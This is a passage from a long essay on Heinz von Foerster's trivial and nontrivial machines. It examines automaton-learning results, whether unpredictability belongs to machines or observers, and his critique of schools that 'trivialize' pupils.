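| 5 | 138 | instant |
| 6 | 554 | instant |
| 14 | 36,350,634 | 36 seconds |
| 24 | 3.8 × 10^13 | 441 days |
| 256 | 1.8 × 10^153 | about 10^140 years |

The last line is the closest result in this literature to von Foerster's "it can't be done", but its cause is different from the one he gave. The machine is tiny, and the tester has probably had the right table since the first second. But the tester cannot rule out another machine, with up to 252 more states, that behaves differently only after some particular long sequence.

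A machine with 256 states is easy to check if the candidate table already contains all of them, because the tester doesn't have to insert any letters beyond the usual one. He needs at most 1,025 approaches and 255 probes, or 261,375 runs of at most 511 letters each. At a million letters a second, that takes a little over two minutes. The test takes much longer when he must allow for more states than he has found.

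### Questions to a teacher

Finding a machine's table is harder than checking one, but Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed how to find it quickly if the learner may ask two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner chooses a sequence and sees how the machine responds, as in an ordinary experiment. In an *equivalence query*, the learner guesses the whole table, and a "teacher" either confirms the guess or supplies a counterexample, a sequence on which it fails.

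Angluin's learner keeps a record with a row for each approach and a column for each probe. When an approach produces a new row of replies, the learner has found a new state, and it extends that approach by each letter of the alphabet. When every extension produces a row already in the record, the record amounts to a transition table, and the learner submits it as a guess. Each counterexample reveals at least one state that the learner had wrongly merged with another, so the number of rejected guesses cannot exceed the number of states. The number of questions grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

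Angluin wrote for machines that only accept or reject a sequence, but the steps also work with von Foerster's letters. If the learner uses the four single letters as probes, the row at the start is BCDA, and the row after A is the same. The rows after B, C and D are CDAB, DABC and DCBA. The twelve remaining approaches yield no new rows. After 17 approaches with four probes each, or 68 runs, the learner's first guess is correct.

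Moore proved that experiments alone can never identify the machine without a bound on its number of states. Equivalence queries alone would eventually identify it, since the learner could go through all possible machines one by one, but according to *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, no method that uses only these queries is fast for every finite automaton. Von Foerster's imaginary computer relies on equivalence queries alone, and letting it run ordinary experiments as well would make its otherwise hopeless search manageable.

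A black box comes without a teacher, so engineers use testing instead. Kocsis and colleagues report that two software libraries for learning automata, LearnLib and AALpy, include the W-method for this purpose. Its guarantee again depends on a bound on the number of states. An observer without such a bound can try random sequences. If his guess about the machine predicts 459 of them without an error, he can be 99 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one in a hundred sequences from the same source. He cannot be certain about the machine, but he has measured how well he can predict it, at least on inputs like those he tried.

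### Doing without a reset

A reset lets the experimenter repeat a question under the same conditions, which von Foerster's observer cannot do. The lack of a reset hardly matters for his own machine, because its replies to A and then B show which rule it was following and therefore which rule it follows now.

| Replies to A, B | Rule before | Rule after | Letter that leads back to #10 |
|---|---|---|---|
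| B, C | #10 | #17 | D |
| C, D | #17 | #19 | C |
| D, A | #19 | #24 | B |
| D, C | #24 | #10 | none needed |

Automata theorists call a sequence whose replies always determine the state the machine ends up in a *homing sequence*. Every finite machine has one, so an observer who has the table can reset this machine himself with at most three letters.

A stranger can identify the machine too, provided he knows it has at most four states. Suppose he sends AB five times. If the machine started at #10, the replies are BC, CD, DA, DC and BC. Four of these are different, so each belongs to one state, and their order shows how AB moves the machine from state to state. He now knows which state the machine is in after each AB. He then sends a letter he has not yet tried in that state, followed by another AB to find out which state the letter led to. Testing all sixteen entries this way takes 48 letters,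 three for each entry. Together with the first ten letters, that makes an unbroken run of 58 if he tests the entries in the best order. He cannot plan that order in advance, so he may need a few more.

He was lucky to hit on AB, because in general an observer must find a homing sequence before he can use one. Rivest and Schapire solved this problem in *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences* (1993), work they had first presented in 1989. Their learner guesses a sequence and treats equal replies to it as a sign that the machine is back in the same state. If that assumption is wrong, the learner sooner or later gets two different answers to what should be the same question, and it lengthens the sequence accordingly. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* combines homing sequences with a random walk and also needs no teacher. The learner sends random letters until it has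 probably passed through every state, and the time this takes is the machine's *cover time*. For von Foerster's machine that is about seven letters on average, because each random letter is equally likely to lead to any of the four rules.

Some machines can never return to their starting state. If the first letter a machine receives sends it permanently into one of two separate sets of states, an observer with a single copy can learn about only one set. Moore's positive theorem excluded such machines by requiring that every state be reachable from every other. Von Foerster's model of an animal in a Y-maze meets this requirement because its eight states form a ring, but a real animal may learn things that no later experience undoes.

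### Locks, ciphers and other hard cases

A combination lock shows that no cleverer method could remove the factor of four in the W-method. Suppose the lock's code uses an alphabet of four letters. The lock replies "open" when the last letter completes the right code and "closed" to every other letter, and a wrong letter sends it back to the beginning. It only has to count how many right letters it has received in a row, so a thirty-letter code needs just thirty states. Until the lock opens, every experiment gives the same result, and each failed code rules out only that code. At a million codes a second, trying all the ten-letter codes takes a second, all the twenty-letter codes twelve days, and all the thirty-letter codes about 36,500 years.

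For locks, the number of candidates does measure the difficulty, because each answer rules out only one. Von Foerster's pessimism is right here, even for locks with far fewer than 256 states. With Angluin's teacher, the learner would guess "always closed" and immediately receive the code as a counterexample, but only because the teacher had done the hard part of finding it.

Other hardness results concern an observer who cannot choose the letters and must work from a given record. Gold, in *Complexity of automaton identification from given data* (1978), proved that finding the smallest machine that fits such a record is NP-hard. No known method for NP-hard problems stays fast as the problems grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that, if that belief is correct, no fast method can even guarantee a machine whose size is at most a fixed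 power of the smallest machine's size.

An observer who wants only good predictions, not a small machine or even a table, may still be unable to get them in a reasonable time. Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic limitations on learning Boolean formulae and finite automata* (1994) that a fast method for predicting every finite automaton from random examples, even slightly better than chance, could also break well-known ciphers such as RSA. If those ciphers are secure, some finite automata will seem to have no pattern to any observer with limited time.

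This comes closer to von Foerster's conclusion than his own argument does, since it covers prediction as well as identification and doesn't assume a clumsy observer. But it applies only to a passive observer. Someone who can choose letters, as Angluin's learner does, and then check the guess on random examples, can learn to predict any finite automaton with a reasonable amount of work. He will still sometimes be wrong. With the lock, for example, he will predict "closed" every time and be right on nearly every sequence anyone is likely to send, without knowing the code.

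### Most machines are easy

Locks are rare among the machines von Foerster counts, because his formula gives every way of filling in a table the same weight, and most of those ways produce nothing like a lock.

In a 256-state machine with four letters, whose outputs and next states are filled in at random, two given states agree on their replies to all four single letters with probability 1/256. There are 32,640 pairs of states, so about 127 pairs will be indistinguishable by one letter. To remain indistinguishable by two letters, a pair must also lead, on each of the four letters, to states that are identical or have the same replies. The chance that even one pair does so is less than one in a million, so sixteen two-letter probes almost certainly tell all the states apart. With at most 1,025 approaches, the observer needs no more than 16,400 runs to find the table, most of them around ten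 letters long.

A full guarantee takes more runs. In a random machine of this size, about five states cannot be reached from the start, so the observer finds only about 251. To rule out other machines with up to 256 states, the observer must insert up to five more letters in each run, which multiplies the number of runs by about a thousand. The total is 17 million runs, which take about seventeen seconds at a million runs a second. Von Foerster's search would take 10^603 years for the same case.

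The Soviet mathematicians Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin developed the general theory in *Finite Automata* (1973). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, which draws on this work, has a striking comparison of worst and typical cases. Suppose an observer has the table and knows that the machine began in one of two states. In the worst case he may need *r* − 1 letters to decide between them, where *r* is the number of states. For almost all machines with *m* inputs and *p* outputs, he needs at most

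log_m(log_p r) + 4

letters. With 256 states and four letters each way the formula gives 5, where the worst case is 255. (Strictly, "almost all" describes what happens as *r* grows, so for a particular size the figure is only a guide.) The same article puts the two sides of the question next to each other: no algorithm can decipher every machine with an unknown number of states, and yet "a great part" of such machines can be deciphered.

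*Efficient learning of typical finite automata from random walks* (1997), by Freund, Kearns, Ron and colleagues, partly answers the objection that a random table is as artificial as a lock. It allows the transitions to be arranged in the most awkward way possible and makes only the outputs random. The learner observed the machine's responses to a single long sequence of random inputs, with no reset and no teacher, and still learned to predict almost all such machines in a reasonable time.

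A machine with a huge number of states can still be practical to identify if it has some structure. One example is a ring of twenty push-button lamps behind a window that shows one lamp at a time. The user can turn the ring by one place or press the lamp in view. The ring has 2^20 internal states, more than a million. Yet every question of the form "if I do this, will the lamp in view be lit?" amounts to asking either whether a particular lamp is lit now or whether it is unlit now, so there are only forty distinct questions. Rivest and Schapire, in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, call the number of such questions the machine's *diversity*, which can be as small as the logarithm of the number of states. For machines whose every move can be undone, like the ring, they found a procedure whose running time depends on the diversity. Judging by the number of states, let alone the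 number of candidate tables, would greatly overestimate the work.

### Machines that sometimes slip

All of this assumes that the machine is deterministic and that the observer reads it correctly. Gaines, a computer scientist who studied how to infer structure from behaviour, found that the problem changes abruptly when a system shows "even the slightest" departure from determinism. If a push-button lamp fails to respond about once in a thousand presses, an observer who insists on a deterministic explanation must blame each failure on some hidden state, perhaps a counter that ran out at that moment. Because the failures come at irregular intervals, he must keep adding states to explain them, and his model grows with the record without ever predicting the next failure.

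If the only errors are in reading the output, repeating the runs corrects them. Suppose the experimenter misreads one letter in a hundred. In the 26 runs that identify von Foerster's machine, he has slightly more than a 50% chance of making at least one mistake. If he does every run five times and takes the majority reading of each letter, the chance of an error in the finished table falls below one in a thousand, though he now needs 130 runs. This works because a reset returns the machine to the same state each time. Without a reset, he first has to establish that the machine is back in the same state before he repeats a run.

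If the machine itself changes state by chance, however, the same run after the same reset can give different results, and an observer can recover at most a table of probabilities. Kocsis and colleagues (2026) go part of the way towards richer machines by extending the W-method to non-deterministic automata, in which a letter may lead to several states at once, and to weighted automata, which attach numbers to the alternatives. But these automata still give one definite answer to each sequence. A non-deterministic automaton, for instance, accepts a sequence if any possible route leads to acceptance. If a machine instead takes one route at random each time, a single run does not give the tester that answer.

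### Which of von Foerster's claims survive

Von Foerster's claim that identification is "in principle unsolvable" is true for an observer who has no upper limit on the machine's number of states, but it is then also true of trivial machines. His claim about the closed loop needs less qualification. Knowing such a limit does not help someone who only watches the endless CADAD, because trillions of different four-state tables produce that sequence.

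An observer can identify the machine von Foerster used to illustrate his claim that identification is impossible, and nearly all the machines his formula counts. His claim does hold for a lock with a few dozen states, and for small machines when the observer must allow for hundreds of states that may not exist. Even an observer who never finds a machine's table may predict its outputs well on familiar inputs, which qualifies the claim that such machines are unpredictable.

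Von Foerster's strongest remaining argument concerns where the observer gets a bound on the number of states. Moore's theorem shows that experiments cannot supply one, so it must come from elsewhere. For a manufactured device, the observer can ask the maker or count the parts. A circuit with ten two-valued memory cells, for example, has at most 1,024 states. Counting an animal's parts also gives a valid bound, but one too large for the W-method to be practical. Three hundred nerve cells, each simply on or off, already allow 2 × 10^90 states. The observer of a living creature therefore has to assume that its behaviour is simpler than its parts allow, and then find out how often that assumption fails.

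## Whether unpredictability belongs to the machine or to its observer

How well an observer can predict von Foerster's four-letter machine depends on what he already knows about it. If he knows the transition table and the rule in force, he can predict every reply. If he knows only that there are at most four states, he must first try about sixty well-chosen letters, and if he knows no limit on the number of states, he can never be certain. The machine is the same in all three cases, which suggests that unpredictability is a relation between a machine and someone trying to predict it. But von Foerster often described it as a property of the machine, and in 1993 he listed it next to dependence on the past.

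Once someone has settled what counts as a device's input and output, whether it is nontrivial depends only on the device. No observer appears in the equations y = f(x, z) and z′ = g(x, z). A push-button lamp goes dark at the second press whether or not anyone is in the room, and a person who insists that it has no internal states is wrong. (If the input is the whole history of presses, even the lamp becomes a fixed function.) This gives von Foerster some reason to attribute unpredictability to the machine, but unpredictability also depends on an observer, because someone has to make the predictions from particular information.

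### What von Foerster's own texts imply

In *Lethology*, von Foerster granted that the table makes any sequence trivial to work out, and then asked why anyone should call such machines nontrivial. He answered that this becomes obvious when we don't know the rules and have to find them by experiment. He can't have meant that publishing the table would make the machine trivial, since the table would still have four changing rules in it. He was using "trivial" to mean both "easy to work out" and "always giving the same output for the same input", and the lamp is trivial only in the first sense.

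"Molecular Ethology" has a subtler version of the same idea. There von Foerster introduced the "finite function machine", which responds to an input with a function, an operation on something else. Such a machine is trivial if its internal function never changes. He remarked that a trivial function machine is "equivalent to a nontrivial finite state machine". He gave no proof, but his later four-letter machine illustrates the equivalence. Each letter moves that machine on by a fixed number of rules, which for B is one. The machine is trivial if we count this move as its response, because B always produces the same move. It is nontrivial if we count the output letter as its response, because B can produce C, D or A. In a footnote, von Foerster added that a function machine may settle on any of several functions, depending on how it started, and that each gives a different nontrivial machine.

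In this example, the label changes because the description does, not because anyone lacks information. The observer therefore matters in two ways, through what he chooses to count as input and output and through what he is able to find out.

The same paper contains a warning to psychologists. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and three black ones, and a blindfolded person draws from it, putting white balls back and leaving black ones out. The chance of drawing white is 1/4 on the first draw, 5/16 on the second and about 0.41 on the third, and it keeps rising until only the white ball is left. Von Foerster showed that such urns obey, to a good approximation, the basic equations that learning theorists of the day used for animals. He denied that the urn learns, saying that an urn is just an urn. In the experiments, he thought, the animals had learned to behave in a way that let the experimenter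 treat them like urns, and the experimenter had learned something about the animals by making them trivial. He proposed turning the research around, to look for what inside an organism lets it make its *environment* into a trivial machine. An animal that has learned where the food is has made its environment trivial by becoming able to predict it, even though the food hasn't moved.

### Chance and necessity

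Von Foerster gave the observer the largest role in *Disorder/Order* (1984), a symposium talk. He contrasted unpredictability, noise and chance with predictability, law and necessity, and held that people mistake all of them for features of things. He argued that necessity comes from our ability to make infallible deductions, and that "Chance arises from the inability to make infallible inductions".

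This fits the four-letter machine very well. Its builder deduces the next letter from the table and the current rule. The stranger has to infer the rule from a run of letters, and that inference can always fail, so a D that is necessary to the builder is a matter of chance to the stranger.

His argument for the general claim is weaker. He measured the order in an arrangement by how short a description it allows, and pointed out that the length depends on the language. The digits 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0 are in alphabetical order when spelled out in English, though they otherwise seem to follow no rule. He concluded that order and disorder are our inventions. But the choice of language has a limited effect. Any general-purpose language can describe a second one, so a description can open with a translation manual and continue in the other language. The shortest descriptions in the two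 languages therefore never differ by more than the length of such a manual. That difference may decide whether a sequence of ten digits counts as ordered, but it hardly matters for a sequence of ten million.

The neuroscientist Karl Pribram raised a better objection in the discussion afterwards. He asked why, if we invent the order we see, things in the laboratory still surprise him when he knows how they are supposed to go. Von Foerster replied that Pribram was so inventive that he even invented his surprises, and that he had been able to see something new because he had stopped looking for explanations. This is charming but incomplete. Someone who expects the lamp to light at every press supplies the expectation, but he doesn't invent the lamp's failure to light.

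### "In principle" and Laplace

Six years later, in *Lethology*, von Foerster said he would discuss "systems that are in principle undeterminable". This seems to conflict with the 1984 talk, in which undeterminability would be a fact about us. The two agree if "in principle" covers only observers who are limited to the machine's inputs and outputs. Moore's theorem supports his claim for those observers if they also have no upper bound on the machine's number of states. He did allow for someone who isn't limited to inputs and outputs, since he always held that the builder determines the machine.

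But he went beyond the narrower claim. The French mathematician Laplace had written that an intelligence that knew the present condition of every particle would find nothing uncertain, past or future. Von Foerster pictured Laplace rejoicing that the universe is a trivial machine and told him that he had rejoiced too early, because there are nontrivial machines. This doesn't refute Laplace, whose intelligence knows the present state of everything and also the forces at work, which amounts to having the table. By von Foerster's own account, any sequence is trivial to determine once both the state and the table are known.

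He would have done better to attack Laplace on the past. When the four-letter machine runs on its own output, the letter C under rule #17 can come from B under #10, from A under #17 or from D under #19. Even with the whole table, nobody can tell from the present which it was. (This doesn't touch Laplace's own physics, whose laws can be run backwards.)

### Glanville's defence of surprise

Glanville later tied unpredictability more explicitly to the observer. In his 2003 essay he called the behaviour of a nontrivial machine unpredictable, without qualification. In *Personal Wonder* he added that it is unpredictable to the outside observer, "who cannot see this second, internal machine".

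Glanville saw this as good news. A world of nontrivial machines can surprise us in ways we can't imagine, so we never fully control it and have to keep learning. He thought the sense of wonder this brings was perhaps the most essentially human experience, and that von Foerster's work had always been about it. Shortly before von Foerster died, Glanville told him this, and he agreed.

Von Foerster had been a semi-professional magician in his youth, and Glanville took conjuring as his model of wonder. Conjuring is a good model of the observer's part in wonder, because a trick amazes the audience and not the performer. Glanville noticed that his amazement disappears as soon as he asks how the trick works, which was the question that interested von Foerster. In a memoir of his boyhood, von Foerster told how he and his cousin Martin, at about eleven, used to visit a famous magic shop in Vienna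 and ask to see illusions they couldn't afford. They watched, left quickly, and worked out how the trick could be done. Their method may not have been the shopkeeper's, but it was good enough to perform.

So wonder gives someone a reason to enjoy not knowing. It is no evidence that he couldn't find out.

### Trivial parts

Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, was puzzled that Glanville had also changed his mind about black boxes without explaining why. In 1982 Glanville described an observer who "whitens" a box by trying inputs until he has a working description of it, while the box, in its way, does the same to him. A second observer could then ignore the first and deal with the box directly. In Glanville's 2009 account, the second observer met only a sealed whole made of the box and the first observer. Nizami's explanation is that Glanville first treated the box and the first observer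 as trivial machines and later as nontrivial ones. Trivial machines don't change when they act on each other, so anyone can take the first observer's place. But when the box and the observer change each other, a later observer cannot separate what the box was like from what has happened to it.

Nizami then made a correction that applies to von Foerster as much as to Glanville. A nontrivial machine can be built from trivial ones, since *f* and *g* are themselves fixed tables. Nizami reversed the title of Glanville's paper, "Inside every White Box there are two Black Boxes trying to get out", to say that every black box has two or more white ones at its core.

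A nontrivial machine built from two trivial machines also needs a store for its internal state *z*, which von Foerster counted as a third component. Without the store, the second machine would only work on the output of the first, and together they would make another trivial machine. The store holds the result of *g* until the next input arrives, which lets the response change. A store that returns what it received one step earlier can respond to the same input in different ways, so it is already a nontrivial machine, and about the simplest there is. But its behaviour isn't mysterious, and any unpredictability in the whole comes from not seeing the parts.

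Nizami also traced von Foerster's design to the engineer George Mealy, who published it in 1955. In Mealy's machines the present input affects the present output directly, while in Moore's the output depends on the state alone. The lamp can be described as a Mealy machine, in which a press in the off state produces light, or as a Moore machine, in which a press moves the lamp to the on state and the lamp gives light whenever it is in that state.

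### The Enigma and the boy who said "green"

The Enigma, the cipher machine German forces used in the Second World War, was a nontrivial machine that its users wanted to be unpredictable. When an operator pressed a letter key, current ran through wired rotors and lit a lamp under another letter. Each keystroke also turned the first rotor by one of its 26 positions, and after a full turn the second rotor advanced, roughly like the digits in a mileage counter, so the same key lit different lamps at different times. Three rotors have 17,576 combined positions.

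An enemy who intercepted an Enigma message saw gibberish. A recipient with the same model, set up according to the same code book, could type in the gibberish and read the message. The machine and its states were the same for both, but only the recipient knew the settings. In one respect the Enigma was simpler than von Foerster's four-letter machine, because its rotors advanced in the same way whichever key the operator pressed. After a hundred letters, its state depended only on its starting position, not on which letters had been typed.

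A person can be unpredictable in ways that an Enigma machine could not. Von Foerster's favourite example of human nontriviality was a child who, when asked how much two times three is, says "green" or "that's how old I am". The Enigma's maker had fixed the range of its inputs, states and outputs, so it could only respond to a letter by lighting one of its 26 lamps. People learn to respond to things that meant nothing to them before, and they give answers that nobody had listed in advance. Von Foerster passed over this difference when he placed the child and the machine under one heading.

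He has a partial answer, which again depends on how the machine is described. "Green" is missing from the list of possible outputs only if the list consists of numbers. If the outputs are strings of letters, the list includes "green", "six" and every sentence in English. How far the child's answer falls outside the possible outputs therefore depends on what the teacher was prepared to count as an answer.

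Learning is harder to handle this way. A fixed table representing a person who later learns Chinese would have to contain, from the start, every state that person might ever be in. Such a table is conceivable, but nobody could write it out, and it would explain nothing about how people learn.

### From hidden states to persons

In a 1984 lecture on management, which Nizami quotes, von Foerster described a machine with two internal states that responds to the letters U, S, A with either 111 or 000, depending on the state it starts in. He joked that this seemed to show "different political persuasions". The joke treats a thing with hidden states as someone with a mind of their own, a step he took seriously elsewhere. He said his talk on order and disorder rested on autonomy, responsibility and choice, and he ended it with the rule that one should always act so as to increase the total number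 of choices.

Neither hidden states nor unpredictability is enough to make something free. Lamps and combination locks have hidden states, and dice are unpredictable, but none of them decides anything. A friend who has never broken a promise is easy to predict, but we don't consider her less free for that, and keeping her next promise is as much her own doing as keeping the first.

Von Foerster's position in 1984 makes the difficulty worse. If unpredictability reflects the observer's inability to predict, and autonomy means being unpredictable, then a man becomes less autonomous as his wife gets to know him, and is more autonomous with strangers than with her. Von Foerster has to give up one of the two ideas.

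I think von Foerster would have given up the link between autonomy and unpredictability, because he had another basis for autonomy in autopoiesis. This notion came from the Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela and their colleague Ricardo Uribe, and von Foerster glossed it as the organization that computes its own organization. A living cell makes its own components and the Enigma did not, a difference that does not depend on the observer. But a bacterium also makes itself, and it may be quite predictable and is certainly not responsible for anything. The argument does not use the distinction between trivial and nontrivial machines.

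### The distinction in medicine

Ivanovas (2005), in *Trivial and non‐trivial machines in the animal and in man*, used the distinction to criticize claims that genes cause particular behaviours and diseases. Ivanovas held that such claims link a genetic finding directly to an observed trait and leave out recursive processes, in which the results of earlier events affect later ones. In von Foerster's terms, they describe the patient as a trivial machine with a gene as input and a disease as output.

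Human bodies are nontrivial because their responses depend on their history. A child who catches measles falls ill, but the same child exposed again years later almost always stays well. A first dose of penicillin may do no harm, and a later one may set off an allergic reaction. Doctors can still predict immunity to measles with great confidence, so a patient's nontriviality doesn't rule out sound predictions.

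The distinction between trivial and nontrivial machines doesn't settle whether a particular genetic claim is true. Huntington's disease nearly fits the simple picture of a gene causing a disease, since a long enough repeat in a single gene leads to the disease in practically everyone who lives to the usual age of onset. Phenylketonuria doesn't fit, because the gene variants damage the brain only if the child eats a normal diet, but adding diet as a second input repairs much of the account without recursion. Researchers can use the distinction to decide what to check, but they need evidence about the disease to find the answer.

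### What von Foerster can still say

Von Foerster can accept that unpredictability depends on the observer and ask which observers there are. The builder of a machine may have the table that specifies its behaviour, but nobody built the human brain and nobody has its table, as von Foerster reminded artificial intelligence researchers who claimed to have machines that work like it. Everyone who tries to predict a person, including that person, therefore has to do so without the table. This is a fact about the present state of knowledge, though, and knowledge comes in degrees, so an observer without the table can still know a good deal.

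A firmer argument starts from von Foerster's complaint that science keeps the observer out of the system he observes. Imagine a box that lights up when someone tells it "you will stay dark" and stays dark when someone tells it "you will light up". It is a trivial machine with only two entries in its table, but even someone who knows both entries cannot tell the box a true forecast of what it will do. People sometimes behave like this when they hear what others expect of them. The forecaster fails because he is part of what he is forecasting, so a faster computer or larger table would not help him. This makes the box a better example of unpredictability "in principle" than a machine that is hard to predict because of the number of candidate machines.

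However, it doesn't separate nontrivial machines from trivial ones, because the box is trivial. The difficulty also goes away if the forecaster writes his prediction down and doesn't show it to the box.

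## Von Foerster's charge that schools and institutions trivialize people

In his 1971 address in Boulder, von Foerster argued that trivialization is useful when people apply it to machines and nature but harmful when they apply it to themselves. He wanted a toaster to toast and a car to obey its driver, and he described agriculture as the discovery that people can trivialize parts of nature, so that someone who tills today will have bread tomorrow. He called the trivialization of people "a dangerous panacea", and his chief example was the school.

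Von Foerster was using "trivialize" more loosely than his definitions allow. If a farmer sows wheat in the same field every year, the harvests usually shrink, so the field's response depends on its history. Farmers keep the harvests good with manure and crop rotation, but the field remains a nontrivial machine. Von Foerster came close to this point in 1990, when he joked that a mechanic who gets a car going again is a professional *trivialisateur* who restores its "apparent" triviality. The distinction matters for children too, because a school might get dependable answers from a child and leave the rest of her mind as it was, or it might take something away from her mind.

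### The question about Napoleon

Von Foerster told his Boulder audience that a child enters school as a nontrivial machine, and nobody knows how she will answer a question. To succeed there, she must give answers that are known in advance. He imagined an examiner asking when Napoleon was born. A pupil who answers "1769" is right and remains a student. A pupil who answers "Seven years before the Declaration of Independence" is marked wrong, and von Foerster wrote the result as "Student = Non-student". Both pupils have named the same year, since the Declaration dates from 1776, and the second has also shown that he knows some American history.

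Von Foerster concluded that tests measure how far students have been trivialized. A perfect score shows that the student is completely predictable, so society can admit him without expecting trouble.

By the definition of a trivial machine, though, a pupil who always answers "seven years before the Declaration of Independence" is as trivial as one who always answers "1769". The only difference is that the first pupil's answer does not match the examiner's key. A test measures how well a pupil's answers match that key on one day, so it cannot show whether he is trivial, which would mean giving the same answer every time the question is asked. Teaching also depends on nontriviality, because a pupil who says "I don't know" before the lesson and "1769" after it has given two answers to the same question, which no trivial machine can do.

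### Legitimate questions and the Grand Inquisitor

Von Foerster called a question "illegitimate" if its answer is known and "legitimate" if its answer is unknown, an idea he credited to Herbert Brün, a composer at the University of Illinois. He wondered what schools would be like if they asked their pupils legitimate questions, and what kind of society would set up such schools. Its members would have to see one another as autonomous, nontrivial beings. He predicted that they would make three astounding discoveries. The first two are that education is a necessity, neither a right nor a privilege, and that education means learning to ask legitimate questions. The third, which would come later and is the most utopian, is that "A is better off when B is better off."

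Von Foerster did not specify who must be ignorant of the answer for a question to be legitimate. If everyone must be, schools would soon run out of questions that children could explore. One example is Christian Goldbach's 1742 guess that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 12 is the sum of 5 and 7. Nobody has proved it, but a ten-year-old could happily spend an afternoon on it. If only the asker must be ignorant, there are plenty of legitimate questions, such as a teacher asking a child what she dreamed last night. On this reading, "When was Napoleon born?" is illegitimate when the teacher asks it and legitimate when a curious pupil does. This fits von Foerster's remark to the same audience that "good" and "obscene" describe a relation between a thing and an observer. It also gives schools a use for known answers, since the curious pupil needs someone who can tell her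 the year.

His own schooldays illustrate his point better than the Napoleon example does. In the preface to his collected essays, he recalled that he could never remember dates and was unsure whether Cleopatra had been the girlfriend of Lincoln, Charlemagne or Caesar. He made himself a timeline on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the left went ten times further back in time. The events he entered were spread almost evenly along it. He wondered whether people forget in proportion to how much they have stored, and this question led to his 1948 book on memory.

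Von Foerster warned in Boulder that anyone who seriously put forward even one of the three discoveries was bound to get into trouble. He closed with the story of the Grand Inquisitor from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Christ returns to Spain and heals the sick, and the Inquisitor has him arrested. At night the Inquisitor visits the cell and tells Christ that people cannot be free, that the Church has to make their decisions, and that he will burn him in the morning. Christ kisses him. In von Foerster's version, the Inquisitor then walks out without closing the door. Von Foerster asked his listeners to keep the door open for such troublemakers.

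Dostoevsky's Inquisitor makes a stronger case than the one in this retelling. He argues that people find freedom a burden and are happier without it. If he is right, better questions in school would not be enough, because many pupils would prefer to be given the answers.

### What the animal experiments lost

The charge against schools grew out of a criticism of animal experiments. In "Molecular Ethology" (1970), von Foerster described what he considered a naive view of learning. An experimenter sorts an animal's actions into "hits" and "misses" by his own standards, then changes their proportions with food, electric shocks or even the removal of organs. On this view, teaching means giving such rewards and punishments. Von Foerster preferred his colleague Gordon Pask's view that a learner develops methods for solving increasingly complex kinds of problems, and a teacher helps this along.

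Experimenters say that an animal has reached "criterion" when it performs a task reliably enough, for example by turning right in nine runs out of ten. Von Foerster described this as the moment when the experimenter has turned the animal into a trivial machine. The Y-shaped maze in his example is trivial too, so the experiment ends with two trivial machines acting on each other. He wondered what researchers meant to measure if they then opened the animal to look for its memory. Nobody can say that a trivial machine has a memory, so the design of the experiment had eliminated what they wanted to study.

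This is a good objection to an experimenter who stops once the animal reaches criterion. But in von Foerster's own model of the Y-maze, a few shocks in the right arm would bring back the left turns, because training had hidden the animal's states without destroying them. Psychologists routinely run a similar test when they stop the food after training, or move it to the other arm, and watch what the animal does.

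### Schools that succeed at the wrong job

The Boulder address carried an epigraph by Brün about how people define a problem. They may blame a faulty part or a malfunction in an otherwise faultless system, in which case a repair will do. Or they may decide that the system is undesirable because it works correctly and produces something they don't want, in which case they need to change the system itself. Von Foerster's complaint about schools was of this last kind, because he thought they were doing very well at producing predictable citizens.

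Brün's essay had come out that year in *Interpersonal Relational Networks*, a volume edited by von Foerster and printed by the Centro Intercultural de Documentación in Cuernavaca, Mexico. Ivan Illich, the priest who had founded the centre, called for an end to compulsory schooling in *Deschooling Society*, published the same year. Von Foerster made the milder proposal that schools ask different questions.

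He returned to the subject on 9 December 1971, in a keynote to the American Society for Cybernetics in Washington. He said that schools aim to "amputate the bothersome internal states" that make people unpredictable and original. As a remedy, he now wanted schools to teach pupils to ask legitimate questions, whereas in Boulder he had imagined pupils answering them.

### "Tests test tests"

In his 1990 address *Lethology*, von Foerster added an account of what schools should do. When someone learns, he said, the number of her internal states grows and the program that connects them becomes richer. Trivialization removes internal states, blocks independent thought and rewards prescribed answers. A teacher who asks for 2 × 3 will accept "6" but not "an even number", "3 × 2" or "my age". "My age" is a nontrivial answer because a six-year-old who gives it is right but would be wrong to give it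 a year later.

A footnote describes a real incident. Von Foerster was visiting a family when their six-year-old son came home from school half an hour late and in tears. The teacher had asked what 3 × 2 is, the boy had answered 2 × 3, everybody had laughed, and she had put him in the corner. Von Foerster told him that the answer was correct and asked whether he could prove it. The boy drew three columns of two dots, said "That's 3 × 2", turned the paper through a right angle, and said "That's 2 × 3." His proof works for any two whole numbers, since turning the paper never changes the number of dots. However, his answer to the teacher had not given the total, 6.

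Von Foerster then argued that tests cannot reveal how a student's mind works, because a nontrivial mind is analytically indeterminable. If tests are instead meant to show how well a school has trivialized its students, they evaluate the school and its tests, not the students. He summed this up as "tests test tests", and pointed out in support that students study exams in order to pass them, which is not the same as studying the subject.

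The beginning of the address fits badly with this argument. Von Foerster opened with the poor state of American schools, quoting a draft report to the California State Board of Education. According to the report, American students came last in international comparisons of how well they understood science, and a national assessment had found their average proficiency in science distressingly low. He called these test results appalling. But if tests measure trivialization, low scores mean that American schools had trivialized their pupils very little. Von Foerster read the scores as most people would, as a sign that pupils had not learned enough science. He had a stronger point when he complained that the report ran to almost 200 pages without a sentence on how students learn.

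### From schools to government, science and forecasting

In Boulder, von Foerster presented trivialization as the root of an "epidemic" in which people were losing the ability to perceive. He saw this epidemic in government language that called an invasion an "incursion", and in the slogan "law and order", which did not specify which laws or what order. He described President Nixon's "silent majority" as a deaf majority that did not want to hear. He also saw the epidemic in the idea that knowledge is a substance teachers pour into pupils. An old Nuremberg broadsheet shows a teacher pouring knowledge into a pupil's head through a funnel.

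Von Foerster traced much of the trouble to a misuse of the scientific method. He said the method assumes that rules observed in the past will hold in the future and that almost everything in the universe is irrelevant to the effect under study. He thought these assumptions unhelpful for anything that develops, such as a growing child or a changing society. He said professional futurists relied on them when they predicted more cars, wider highways, faster planes and bigger bombs, a future in which only the quantities changed.

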